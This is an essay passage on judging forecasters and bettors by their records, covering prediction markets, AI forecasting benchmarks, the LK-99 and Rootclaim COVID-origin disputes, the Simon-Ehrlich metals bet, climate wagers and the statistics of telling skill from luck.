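*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022), a review by the research consultancy Arb, adds that the researchers picked the winning method after the fact, although several others were within 2% of it. In the same study, the project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and the simple average of its forecasters did notably worse. Much of the 34.7% therefore seems to come from the weighting and adjustment. It is still surprising that volunteers using public information could match people with security clearances when both groups traded in markets.

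The analysts may not have been a strong sample of experts, though in some ways they may have been better than typical. *Too soon to tell* (2019) notes that they were a small, self-selected part of the profession, possibly people who like making numerical forecasts and are good at it. On the other hand, a commenter on Arb's review suggests that analysts may have been forecasting outside their specialties, such as an expert on the Horn of Africa forecasting the rouble.

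Comparing forecasters with the analysts' written reports is harder still, because reports use words such as "likely" that readers must interpret, instead of numerical probabilities. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner had readers assign probabilities to the statements in 41 reports and compared these with prices on the analysts' market. The psychologist David Mandel objected that the readers' own forecasting skill almost completely predicted how accurate the reports appeared, with a correlation of 0.98 across five readers. Stastny and Lehner disputed the criticism.

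### Does it need to be real money?

The project's record shows that people will forecast carefully for a place on a leaderboard. Even its markets paid nothing for accuracy, so we can't tell from it whether forecasters would have done better with their own money at stake.

Emile Servan-Schreiber and co-authors compared real-money and play-money markets on American football in 2004 and found no significant difference in accuracy. The Arb review lists two later comparisons. One found the two kinds of market similarly accurate on European football. The other found the same for sport, but found real-money markets more accurate on other events. Sport is easy for play-money markets because anyone can look up the betting odds before trading.

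Servan-Schreiber offers evidence from other subjects in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (2026), the company's own report on 1,141 of its play-money markets since 2014, about 70% of them on elections and geopolitics. Traders start with the same amount of play money and cannot add more, so those who keep losing also lose influence over prices. The best traders have shared €72,000 in prizes over 12 years.

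Hypermind's Brier score halfway through each market's life was 0.119. Polymarket scored 0.155 and Kalshi 0.151 after an adjustment for the mix of subjects. But Hypermind scored every outcome separately, including in markets with many candidates, which makes a low score easy to get. Someone who gives each of six candidates a one-in-six chance scores 0.139 without knowing anything, while someone who gives each answer to a yes-or-no question a 50% chance scores 0.25.

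Hypermind's two-outcome markets avoid this problem and scored 0.125, although that is an average over each market's whole life. The exchanges' scores also come from only 259 and 183 markets, on different questions and in different years. The data don't support ranking the three, so Servan-Schreiber's cautious conclusion that they are in the same range is reasonable.

Real money may matter most for getting people to do expensive research. A leaderboard would have given Théo little reason to pay for private polls.

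### Measuring a record against the price

Suppose the price of a contract rises from 30 to 60 cents over a month, and the event then happens. One forecaster said 55% on the first day and another said 55% on the last. Both have a Brier score of about 0.20, which doesn't account for the market price when each made the forecast. The price itself would have scored 0.49 on the first day and 0.16 on the last, so the first forecaster did much better than the market and the second did slightly worse.

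ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs mainly to test AI systems, allows forecasts to be compared with market prices. Half of its questions come from markets and forecasting sites. For these, entrants receive the market price, or the crowd's forecast on sites without trading, from ten days before their own forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 423,396 of these forecasts. By 11 August 2026, 442 of 527 entries had done significantly worse than the market, and none had reliably done better after a correction for the number of entries tested.

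The test uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, although Dominus describes the entrants as losing to the price they were shown. The newer price had a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084 for the older one, so an entrant that copied the price in its prompt would have scored slightly worse than the newer price. The institute defends using the newer price because these entrants have tools, which could presumably look it up. Dominus also compares the entrants with the older price, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than a forecaster who copied it.

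Seeing a market price can make a forecaster look more skilled than it is, as the scores of the institute's own baseline models show. On a scale where 100 is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 50, the typical model scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. A reader who saw only the 68.1 might think these models were skilled forecasters, but they would have scored higher, at 70.9, by copying the price.

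Two entries came close to showing that they could beat the market: an AI system called Cassi (p = 0.004) and the median of 39 superforecasters who answered questions in July 2024 (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that neither needs a correction for multiple tests because other people had singled them out beforehand. This argument works for the superforecasters, whom the institute recruited as a benchmark before any of the questions had settled. It is weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it was doing well on the same leaderboard.

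The superforecasters scored 0.083 on 57 settled market questions, better than the market's 0.100. This is modest evidence that a selected group can improve on a market price it has seen, and it comes from a single day's forecasts. The result agrees with Good Judgment's own comparison with Polymarket on central banks.

### AI systems in the tournaments

In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI systems were about as accurate as the superforecasters. It cautioned that its human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the comparison relied on statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected to the old human baseline and argued that an AI system anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services,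 but its second point matters to anyone who wants to know whether a market price is wrong.

The published scores are also hard to compare over time. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts since 2024 and their advantage over the market had not changed. The index adds the average difficulty of all the market questions to each entrant's result, and that average had risen.

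AI systems have done better in contests against people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the top two places and an AI system came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reproduces the summer contest's standings on 20 August, when a bot called laertes led and Cassi was fourth. AFP reported that AI systems held the top two places when the contest ended in September, the first time an AI system had won.

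This is consistent with the ForecastBench result. The Cup ranks entrants against each other, so its winner hasn't necessarily beaten a market price. Most of the 527 ForecastBench entries were also much weaker than the few bots at the top of the Cup. With only about fifty questions and many entrants, luck strongly influences who finishes first.

Metaculus separately compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. Wilson (2026) reported in December, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that their lead was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. The summer lead is far too small to distinguish from zero (p = 0.935).

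Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually. The near-tie also depended on selecting the best bots, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points per question.

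## Two disputed scientific claims: LK-99 and the origin of COVID-19

Tournament questions settle on a date known in advance, but the scientific disputes Hanson had in mind often have no such date. Laboratories could check within weeks whether LK-99 was a superconductor. People have also staked hundreds of thousands of dollars on the origin of COVID-19, which may never be known for certain.

### A superconductor that laboratories could test

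Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but the known ones need severe cold, very high pressure or both. In July 2023, three researchers in South Korea posted a preprint about LK-99, a lead compound containing copper. *Room Temperature, Ambient Pressure Superconductivity*, a forum post about the preprint, reports their claim that LK-99 superconducts at ordinary pressure and at any temperature up to at least 400 K (127°C).

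Other laboratories immediately started making LK-99. By the end of July, groups at Beihang University in Beijing and India's National Physical Laboratory had samples that did not superconduct. Researchers in Wuhan then posted a video of a speck partly levitating above a magnet, which sustained hopes that the material was a superconductor. By mid-August, a Beijing group had traced the sudden drop in resistance to a copper sulphide impurity, and a German group had grown pure crystals that were insulators.

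On 31 July 2023, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten wrote in *Surely Nobody’s Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck* that two large LK-99 markets were within a percentage point of each other, which he took as a sign that they were working. He changed his mind four weeks later in *Mantic Monday 8/28/23*. Prices had peaked in the 40s on Manifold and in the 40s to 50s on Polymarket and Kalshi, then dropped to between 5 and 10. He now thought traders had followed the media excitement and ignored the physicists, since the best physicists he knew had been very sceptical all along. The markets' earlier agreement was weak evidence that they were working, because traders on one exchange can see the price on another.

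Metaculus seems to have done better. The 417 forecasters on *Will the first independent replication attempt confirm the discovery* (2023) gave a 10% chance, but their question covered only the first attempt. Someone who agreed with a price of 40 cents, and so gave LK-99 a 40% chance of being real, should also answer 10% if a first attempt to make a real superconductor works a quarter of the time. Alexander's impression was that Metaculus's raw forecasts otherwise looked like everyone else's.

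### Who sold LK-99, and why the price stayed high

One failed claim, like a single election, cannot show that 45% was too high. Someone who began by thinking 5% and 45% equally likely to be right would be only 63% confident in the lower figure after the failure. Alexander's argument that he had predicted the result himself is also weak, because however a coin lands, somebody will have predicted it.

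His better evidence is that the largest bets against LK-99 on Manifold came from superforecasters, traders near the top of the site's rankings and two of its co-founders. He recognised nobody of similar standing among the largest buyers. The sceptics had earned their reputations on other questions, so anyone who gave extra weight to good track records would have estimated a probability well below the market price before the decisive results came in.

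Publicity about LK-99 brought roughly 500 extra active users to Manifold, which gives newcomers free points to trade with, and traders who thought the price was too high lacked the money to bring it down. Free points can't explain the similar prices on Polymarket and Kalshi, where people were risking dollars. Alexander's own bet suggests that slow deposits were a reason. He put $100 on "no" at Kalshi and would have bet more, but the site took too long to accept his money. He made $30. He would have made $84 if he had bought "no" when "yes" was at 50 cents and sold when "yes" was at 8 cents.

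Even this question needed a lot of interpretation. Polymarket's contract required two replications by researchers unconnected with the original team before the end of 2023. Manifold's *Will the LK-99 room temp, ambient pressure superconductivity pre-print replicate before 2025?* (2023) allowed another year, and on 5 August its creator added rules about samples that contained materials outside the original recipe. A failed replication doesn't rule out success in a better attempt, so people who had bet "no" had to wait for the deadline. Manifold's market, which attracted 6,600 traders, paid the "no" bettors in January 2025, about 16 months after the scientific question was effectively closed.

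### The Rootclaim debate

Researchers have no test of COVID-19's origin equivalent to trying to replicate LK-99. One theory is that the virus passed to people from an infected animal, most likely at the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan. The other is that it escaped from a laboratory, and Wuhan has a leading one that studies bat coronaviruses.

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur who sold a company to PayPal for $169 million, founded Rootclaim to settle such arguments with Bayes' rule. Its analysts start from prior odds and multiply them by a factor for each piece of evidence. *High Stakes Bet on CoViD's Origins*, a blog post written before the debate, gives their probability of an accidental release of an engineered virus as 89%. Wilf offers to bet $100,000 on any Rootclaim conclusion. Peter Miller, a programmer with no debating experience, accepted the bet on COVID-19's origin.

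Alexander describes the contest in *Practically-A-Book Review*. He had a personal interest in it, since he held the stakes for a $1,000 fee and later bet on a natural origin. Each side put up $100,000. They agreed on two judges found through the blog's forum: Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician who had worked on viruses. The judges received $5,000 each for about 100 hours of work.

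The three sessions covered the early cases, the virus's genetics and how to weigh the evidence. In each, both sides had an hour and a half to present, followed by three hours of questions. Each judge could then choose a laboratory origin, a natural origin or neither. According to *Did CoViD-19 come from a lab?*, a side won the bet only if both judges chose it. *High Stakes Bet*, an earlier post on the same blog, had assumed that one vote and one abstention would be enough.

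The stake was a large part of Miller's savings. He thought a fair judge would side with him 80% of the time, so two independent judges would both go against him only 4% of the time. But the judges were watching the same debate. If they always agreed, his risk of losing was 20%.

Miller's main evidence was that the first confirmed patient was a vendor at the market and half of the first 40 patients had some connection with it. Only about one person in 10,000 in Wuhan worked there, so he gave a laboratory virus a 1-in-10,000 chance of first appearing in a vendor. Wilf replied that a virus already in the city would take off in a crowded, badly ventilated hall. A later outbreak in Beijing had also started at a seafood market, which had no wild animals. Miller blamed that outbreak on contaminated frozen fish.

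Wilf's side relied on the laboratory's location and on the virus's furin cleavage site, a short stretch of its genome that helps it infect the human airway. None of the virus's known close relatives has one. In 2018 the Wuhan Institute of Virology and American partners had applied for money to add such sites to bat viruses. Miller answered that the funder had rejected the proposal, and that the institute's published lists contained no virus similar enough to serve as a starting point. He also argued that this site was a strange choice for an engineer, because scientists at the time would have expected it to work badly.

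Both judges chose a natural origin.

### How traders read the verdict

Before the debate, Manifold's traders gave Miller about a one-in-three chance of winning. His price rose steeply in January 2024 when the first videos came out, though Alexander suspects that some of the later rise came from hints in the participants' behaviour. Anyone who bought at 33 cents tripled their money. Although traders had initially favoured Miller's opponent, the 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other experts in one survey leaned towards the natural origin that Miller argued for.

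The price on the origin itself moved much less. Alexander reports that the probability of a laboratory origin fell from about 70% to 60%, and *Did CoViD-19 come from a lab?* reports a fall from roughly 75% to 65%. If the judges are right 80% of the time, their verdict should lower a probability of 70% to 37%. A fall to 60% would make sense if they were right only 61% of the time.

So traders either thought the verdict was weak evidence about the virus's origin or, as Alexander suggests, mostly hadn't watched the debate. The price on Manifold's *Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?* fell by 13 points when the 15-hour debate came out and by 12 when Alexander published his summary of it on his blog.

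### Wilf's complaint about the judges

Wilf did not change his mind, and Rootclaim raised its probability of a laboratory leak. In *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) blames the loss on how the judges combined the two sides' numbers. Rootclaim avoids extreme factors because the analysis behind them may be wrong. Wilf says he could have called the furin site a one-in-a-million coincidence under a natural origin, but used one in 20. Miller had no such policy. Wilf argues that when the judges couldn't decide who was right on a point, they settled on something like an average, which favoured whoever had given the more extreme number.

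The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a judge can't decide between the two debaters' odds on a piece of evidence and takes their geometric mean. Miller says the market evidence favours a natural origin by 10,000 to 1 and Wilf says it is worthless, or 1 to 1, so the judge uses 100 to 1. Wilf says the furin site favours a laboratory origin by 20 to 1 and Miller says it is worthless, so the judge uses 4.5 to 1. Combined, these favour a natural origin by about 22 to 1. If Wilf had instead claimed a million to 1 for the furin site, the same judge would have favoured a laboratory origin by 10 to 1.

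The judges deny that they decided by averaging the two sides' numbers. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words on the evidence and added a calculation only because it seemed fair after he had criticised Rootclaim's. Van Treuren worked through the question separately and reached the same answer. Wilf's complaint is a good argument against scoring a debate by averaging, but averaging probably isn't why he lost. He had conceded in his closing statement that Miller might know more about the subject than anyone else in the world.

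The calculations disagreed too widely to be much use. Alexander collected six, from the two sides, both judges, another viewer and himself, and they differed by 23 orders of magnitude. Miller's was the most extreme, though Alexander accepts in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* that Miller meant it as a joke. Even the four neutral analysts' results differed by a factor of 50, enough to turn an 80% chance of a laboratory leak into less than 8%.

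Wilf offered a rematch, preferably in writing and with more feedback from the judges during the debate, but Miller declined. Writing would reduce the advantage of a quick memory, which Miller evidently has.

### A market that may never settle

Manifold's market on the origin of COVID-19 has attracted more than 2,000 traders. Its creator, Isaac King, will settle it when he is at least 98% confident of the answer and expects no important new evidence soon. He has promised to consult other users and not to bet. If he never becomes that confident, the market stays open indefinitely.

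In June 2025 the price for a laboratory origin of COVID-19 was 47%. On Manifold it was 27% by February 2026 and 25% by April. Someone who bet against a laboratory origin in June, at 53 points a share, had shares worth 75 points by April, a gain of about 42%, although nobody had established where the virus came from.

Traders in such a market profit mainly by predicting what other traders will think. Metaculus ran a question on the market's price, *Will the Manifold market "Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?* (2025), which drew 847 forecasters before the site annulled it. Tying up money, the usual objection to very long contracts, is less of a problem here because Manifold lends traders their points back after a few months. But a trader who is right about the virus's origin may still never earn any points for it.

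### Where opinion stands in 2026

Scientists who have reviewed the evidence mostly favour an animal origin, but they don't regard the question as closed. In June 2025 an advisory group of 27 experts reported to the World Health Organization, which said that all hypotheses had to remain under consideration because much of the information needed to judge them was missing (WHO, 2025). In their own summary, published in *Nature* in February 2026, 23 of the group's original members wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin (Venter, Manuguerra and colleagues, 2026, *COVID's origins*).

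According to a summary by the neurologist Steven Novella for Science-Based Medicine, they also say that China has not supplied the laboratory staff's health records or the safety audits they asked for. China's health commission says it has shared everything relevant. Four original members did not sign the group's report, three of them because it included the laboratory hypothesis at all.

Some scientists dissent in the other direction. The physicist Michael Weissman argues in *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable* (2026) that the virus reached people earlier and somewhere other than the market. His *Open Letter to Scott Alexander* disputes Alexander's use of Bayes' rule.

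The US government leans towards a laboratory origin for COVID-19, though its intelligence agencies have been divided. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory the more likely source, with low confidence, and China's embassy said the assessment had no credibility (Fortune, 2025). The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the true origin. In July 2026 the release of diaries by Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist during the pandemic, revived the argument (Carlson, *Animal spillover?*, NPR, 2026).

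Alexander cites polling from around the time of the debate in which 66% of Americans believed COVID-19 came from a laboratory leak and 16% believed it had a natural origin. The leak theory is therefore a dissenting view among virologists but not among the American public.

### Betting on what superforecasters will think

Good Judgment surveyed its superforecasters on the question between December 2023 and February 2024. *Superforecasting the Origins of the Covid-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports average probabilities of 74% for a natural origin, 25% for a research accident and 1% for anything else. The accident figure isn't strictly comparable with Manifold's price because it includes cases in which researchers caught the virus while collecting samples in the wild, which Manifold's rules exclude.

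After more than 750 comments over ten weeks, the group had not reached agreement, and ten of the 54 members still thought an accident was more likely. Members roughly agreed on how often viruses jump from animals to people. They disagreed mostly about whether Chinese officials had acted as if they were hiding an accident or as an authoritarian government would in any crisis.

In August 2026, Alexander disclosed in *Open Thread 446* that he had made a bet about such surveys two years earlier. His anonymous opponent or opponents would have won if new evidence had shifted polls of superforecasters in favour of a laboratory leak. The latest poll favoured a natural origin by about as much as before. Alexander won $250,000, and Miller, who had joined the bet, won a similar amount. Alexander has not published the odds, so the sum doesn't show how confident either side was.

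He had kept the bet secret to avoid influencing the result. He admits that he relied at least as much on people's stubbornness as on the evidence about the virus. He reasoned that decisive evidence rarely turns up between four and six years after an event, and that people seldom change their minds for anything less.

### What each contract pays for

| Contract | What it pays for | Who decides | Deadline |
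| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LK-99 on Manifold | A successful replication | Laboratories, with the market's creator ruling on doubtful cases | End of 2024 |
| Rootclaim debate | Persuading two judges | The judges | After three sessions |
| COVID-19 origin on Manifold | One person becoming 98% confident | The market's creator | None |
| Alexander's bet | A change in superforecasters' opinion | A poll of superforecasters | About two years |

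Laboratories would almost certainly have confirmed LK-99 if it had worked, so a bet on replication was very nearly a bet on the truth. A trader betting on a panel's verdict also has to estimate how likely the panel is to recognise the truth. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a panel comes to favour a laboratory leak as the origin of COVID-19. The table shows what the contract is worth to a dissenter who is 90% sure of a leak and to a sceptic who puts the probability at 10%.

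| | Responsive panel | Stubborn panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance the panel favours a leak if there was one | 80% | 6% |
| Chance the panel favours a leak if there was none | 20% | 2% |
| Value to the dissenter | 74 cents | 5.6 cents |
| Value to the sceptic | 26 cents | 2.4 cents |

With the stubborn panel, two people whose probabilities for a lab leak differ by 80 percentage points would value the contract within about three cents of each other. If it is priced at 10 cents, the dissenter should sell it, even though she believes in a leak. She would then win money because the panel was not persuaded, and her betting record would look like that of someone who favoured a natural origin. If the panel would never accept a leak whatever the evidence, the contract is worthless to her even if she is certain of a leak and correct.

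For the same reason, Alexander's win is hardly evidence about the virus's origin. If superforecasters are as stubborn as the second panel, their failure to shift would lower a 50% belief in a leak to 49%. If they are like the responsive panel, that belief would fall to 20%. His own explanation of the bet suggests that 49% is closer.

Settling a question by official statements has the same problem. In February 2020 Metaculus opened *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), a question on whether these agencies would call a laboratory origin more likely than not. It settled as "no", which shows what the agencies were willing to say by the deadline.

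### Why use a panel anyway

Without a panel, a question like this one usually goes unsettled. The Rootclaim debate produced an answer within months and gave both sides a reason to do the research. Miller said that people make good money spreading doubtful theories and almost none debunking them, and that Wilf's offer was a rare exception.

Some panels do respond to arguments. Alexander was close to 50–50 before he watched the debate and gave a natural origin 90% afterwards. In December 2023 the client who commissioned Good Judgment's survey sent the superforecasters questions and a reading list covering both theories. Their average for a natural origin fell from 73% to 67%, then recovered as they studied genetic evidence and past outbreaks. They also said that evidence such as records of Chinese researchers ordering DNA that unmistakably matched the virus would change their minds. A dissenter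 who expects such records to surface has a reason to bet on the panel.

It is hard to find judges whom both sides will accept. Wilf and the anti-vaccine campaigner Steve Kirsch agreed in principle to debate vaccines for $500,000, then spent more than a year arguing over judges. Alexander points out that nobody could fairly judge a debate on whether the Earth is flat, because sensible people have already decided and anyone still undecided is too strange to trust. Panels therefore work best on questions that divide informed people and worst on claims that only a lone dissenter believes.

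A longer deadline helps because it leaves time for evidence that even a reluctant panel would accept. In Hanson's market on continental drift, geologists would have judged the claim after a century, but bettors would have forgone a lot of interest on their stakes. If Wegener had instead bet in 1915 on what geologists would think two years later, he would have lost.

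## Public wagers between named opponents

Two people who disagree can also bet directly with each other on a published number, without a market or a panel. The best-known modern example is a bet on metal prices.

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, warned in his 1968 bestseller *The Population Bomb* that a growing population would outrun its resources. The economist Julian Simon thought that more people meant more inventors, and that scarcity raises a material's price, which gives people a reason to find more of it or a substitute. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026) calls Simon a contrarian, but he disagreed more with ecologists than with mainstream economists, many of whom shared his view of markets, according to the article.

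In 1980 Simon offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper, and let his opponents choose which ones. Ehrlich accepted, together with the physicists John Harte and John Holdren. They picked copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. Simon would pay them the difference if the basket cost more in 1990 after allowing for inflation, and they would pay him if it cost less.

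*Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) treats the bet as a short sale by Simon, who gained if the basket's price fell and lost if it rose. Ehrlich's group could lose at most the basket's $1,000 value, while Simon's potential loss had no upper limit. He would have owed $2,000 if the price had tripled.

In October 1990 Simon received a cheque for $576.07 and a sheet of metal prices, with no note, as Weeks (2014) recounts in a review of Paul Sabin's book *The Bet*. Consumer prices had risen by almost 60% since 1980, so the cheque was worth about $360 in 1980 dollars, which matches the 36% fall in the basket's real price that Pooley and Tupy (2020) give in *Luck or insight?* Without the adjustment for inflation, the basket cost about the same in 1990 as in 1980.

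Simon's admirers took the result as proof that ingenuity overcomes scarcity. Ehrlich gave several answers over the years, which Simon collected in an essay that Bradley (2021) reprints in *The Special Case of Paul Ehrlich*. Ehrlich told a student newspaper that the bet meant nothing. On the BBC he said, "You can lose making an excellent bet." Simon agreed, but pointed out that someone who believes this should be eager to bet again, and Ehrlich wasn't. Ehrlich also wrote that Simon had goaded him into the bet, although in 1980 he and his colleagues had said they wanted to accept "before other greedy people jump in".

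Ehrlich died in March 2026, aged 93. In Legal Planet's obituary, a friend of his writes that Ehrlich later admitted he had not known enough economics in 1980 to see how strongly markets push commodity prices down. The friend argues that Ehrlich was right about something more important. Clean air and a stable climate have no market price, so no bet on metals could have tested his worries about them. That is true, but it was a reason to refuse the bet in 1980, and many of his predictions had been about running out of things that do have prices.

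### The same bet in other decades

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, repeated the bet for every ten-year period from 1900–1910 to 1998–2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8%. The decade of the actual bet was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich. Kiel and colleagues conclude that in any gamble it is better to be lucky than good.

The figures from Kiel and colleagues show that Simon could easily have lost, but they are weaker evidence for Ehrlich than they look. The periods overlap, so one boom or slump affects up to ten of them. The data contain only about ten separate decades, and winning six out of ten would not be much different from chance. An earlier analysis they cite gave Simon five of the ten decades in the twentieth century.

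The average gain also depends heavily on one period. Kiel and colleagues' 2009 working paper covered periods ending by 2007 and reported an average of 10.5%. If the later version changed nothing except adding 1998–2008, that period must have returned about 240% to raise the average to 12.8%.

Averages of this kind favour the buyer even when prices have no trend. Suppose a metal doubles in price over one decade and halves over the next. It ends where it started, but the two returns are +100% and −50%, an average gain of 25%. The same happens within a basket if one metal doubles while another halves. This may explain how Ehrlich could win most of the re-runs even though, according to Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet*, the five metals cost roughly what they did in 1900. The world now produces 40 times as much copper a year as it did then and 250 times as much nickel, which is better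 evidence for Simon than the bet was.

Emmett and Grabowski, quoted by the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2022), say Simon should have insisted on as many resources as possible, because the prices of a few metals can go against the general trend by chance. Letting Ehrlich choose five made Simon's offer more impressive, but it also made the bet a weaker test. If Simon had a 60% chance of winning under his own theory and a 40% chance under Ehrlich's, his win should have made a reader who began undecided only 60% confident in Simon's theory.

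Simon lost his other completed wager. In 1996 he bet $1,000 that timber would be cheaper in five years, but he paid after one year because he no longer expected to win. In 1998 the economist David Henderson offered to bet Paul Krugman $10,000 that any five natural resources would be cheaper in ten years, but nobody took the bet. The ten years that followed had the highest return in Kiel and colleagues' data. When a reader of Henderson (2009) worked out that copper had risen from $1,656 to $8,292 and oil from about $12 to $132, Henderson replied that he felt "relieved".

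### Betting on global warming

Temperature suits such a bet better than metal prices do, because averaging over several years removes much of the noise. In 2005 the British climate modeller James Annan bet $10,000 against two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev. According to DeSmog's *A 12-Year-Old Bet on Global Warming Is About to Pay Out* (2017), Annan would win if 2012–2017 was warmer than 1998–2003 in the US government's climate data.

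He won easily. If his chance of winning was 95% under mainstream climate science and 30% under his opponents' theory, the result would move an undecided reader from 50% to 76% confidence in the mainstream view, a much larger change than the metals bet could justify.

But Annan was still waiting for his money in October 2018, according to *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost* (Waldman, 2018). By February 2021 the Russians still had not paid and had not answered email for two years, according to RealClimate (2021).

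Few sceptics were willing to stake much. Annan had opened his offer to researchers and conservative thinkers who rejected mainstream climate science. Later, at a Cambridge conference where most of the audience doubted that people were affecting the climate much, the economist Chris Hope offered a £1,000 bet that 2015 would be hotter than 2008. The geologist Ian Plimer and the engineer Alan Rudge accepted and lost, and Hope made £1,334, as dana1981 (2016) describes in *A climate scientist and economist made big bucks betting on global warming*.

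Around 2011, readers of the climate-sceptic blog NoTricksZone bet readers of another blog, Skeptical Science, that the decade to 2020 would be cooler than the one before. According to Daily Kos' *Losing Climate Bet Will Only Reinforce Pierre Gosselin's Denial* (2020), a partisan account, a couple of dozen sceptics pledged just over $5,000, about $200 each, while 11 people on the other side pledged $14,080, nearly $1,300 each. The obvious reading is that the sceptics were less sure, though they may have been poorer. They lost, and the money was to go to charity.

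Even odds on "warmer or cooler" don't suit many sceptics, though, because someone who expects half as much warming as models project should expect to lose a bet on cooling and has good reason to decline it. The two sides would disagree about whether warming will exceed, say, three-quarters of the projected amount, so they could bet on that instead.

People on the alarmed side have lost bets too. William Connolley, an early RealClimate contributor, won a series of bets against people who predicted that Arctic summer ice would soon vanish. He mostly assumed that the existing trend would continue, an approach that also worked against climate skeptics. His bet with the climate writer Joe Romm was also unpaid as of 2021.

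Traders of weather futures don't have to find an opponent or risk that he won't pay. These exchange-traded contracts pay out according to the temperatures a weather station records over a month or season, and the exchange guarantees payment. They can also be used to test what traders believe. If prices reflected only the average weather of past decades while the climate warmed, anyone who trusted the climate models could keep buying contracts that pay out in warm weather and expect a profit. *Market Expectations of a Warming Climate* (Schlenker and Taylor, 2021) is a study of what traders expect. Because the contracts settle soon, their prices mainly reflect views about the warming so far. A trader could accept a climate model's projection for next winter and still doubt its projection for 2100.

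### Bryan Caplan's 20 wins

Annan and Simon each made only a few bets, but Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, has bet regularly. As of 1 January 2020, he had 20 wins and no losses. According to the economics blog Econlib, the chance of calling 20 coin tosses in a row correctly is less than one in a million, and while a few of the millions of investors will have amazing records by luck, very few public intellectuals bet openly.

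Luck alone is a poor explanation for Caplan's record. If the bets were independent, someone whose average chance of winning each one was below 86% would win 20 in a row less than 5% of the time. Caplan therefore probably had a large advantage in most of his bets, though the record doesn't show where it came from.

In February 2016 the journalist Steven Pearlstein bet Caplan $50 at even odds that Ted Cruz would win the Republican presidential nomination. Caplan explained that he accepted because betting markets gave Cruz about a 10% chance (Econlib, 2016), which made his expected profit $40. He didn't need an opinion about Cruz, only someone willing to offer odds far from the market price. Staking the same $50 against Cruz in the market, at 90 cents a contract, would have earned him about $5.60 if Cruz lost.

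Caplan won the Cruz bet at even odds, when the market price implied he had a 90% chance of winning. Someone who makes twenty bets, each with a 90% chance of winning, will win them all 12% of the time. If each has a 95% chance, that rises to 36%. If Caplan's other bets were like the one on Cruz, his record would show that he is good at spotting overconfident people, but would be no evidence that he can beat a market price. Checking this would require the market price on the day he made each bet.

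Caplan chose the questions as well as the opponents. His twentieth win was a bet that no country would leave the European Union by the end of 2019, and Britain left on 31 January 2020. Another win seems to have depended on whether reading *Climate Shock*, a book on the dangers of warming, would change his mind, so it gives outsiders evidence about Caplan rather than about the climate. The opponent paid but complained that Caplan had been closed-minded. Caplan replied on Econlib that he had warned him about that beforehand.

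Caplan is fairly modest about his record. A 2020 Econlib post, apparently by him, says that most thinkers who could beat him "neither know nor care that there's a race".

### How many bets it takes

Suppose a bettor wins 60% of her even-odds bets in the long run. This is a large advantage, but it takes many bets to tell her from someone tossing a coin. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of p, the number of bets needed is approximately:

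n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

| True win rate at even odds | Bets needed |
| --- | --- |
| 55% | 616 |
| 60% | 153 |
| 70% | 37 |
| 80% | 15 |

With 150 bets, she would have to win at least 86 to pass. At one bet a month, making 150 would take more than 12 years. Piers Corbyn made about 150 weather bets with William Hill in six months, though bets on the same month's weather are not fully independent. If each bet took ten years to settle, as Simon's did, hardly anyone could settle enough in a lifetime without making many at once on unrelated subjects.

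The calculation also assumes that we chose the bettor before seeing her results. If 1,000 people bet on coin tosses, on average about one of them will win ten in a row. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 have a 60% chance of winning each bet and the other 900 guess. On average, 0.6 of the skilled people and 0.9 of the guessers will win ten in a row, so a perfect record of ten is still more likely to belong to a guesser. The same problem affects statistical tests on trading accounts, where there are over a million records to choose from.

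People tend to overlook the role of luck. Investors' Chronicle's *Don't ignore luck* (2021) describes research in which people paid for coin-toss predictions from others who had happened to call earlier tosses correctly. In the M6 investment challenge, a contest between teams running portfolios, Staněk (2024) found too little evidence that the best risk-adjusted returns exceeded what chance would produce among so many teams. He also shows that a team trying to finish first may do best with a different portfolio from one seeking the highest expected return. Among public commentators, a bold contrarian bet can be attractive for the same reason, even to someone who expects to lose it.

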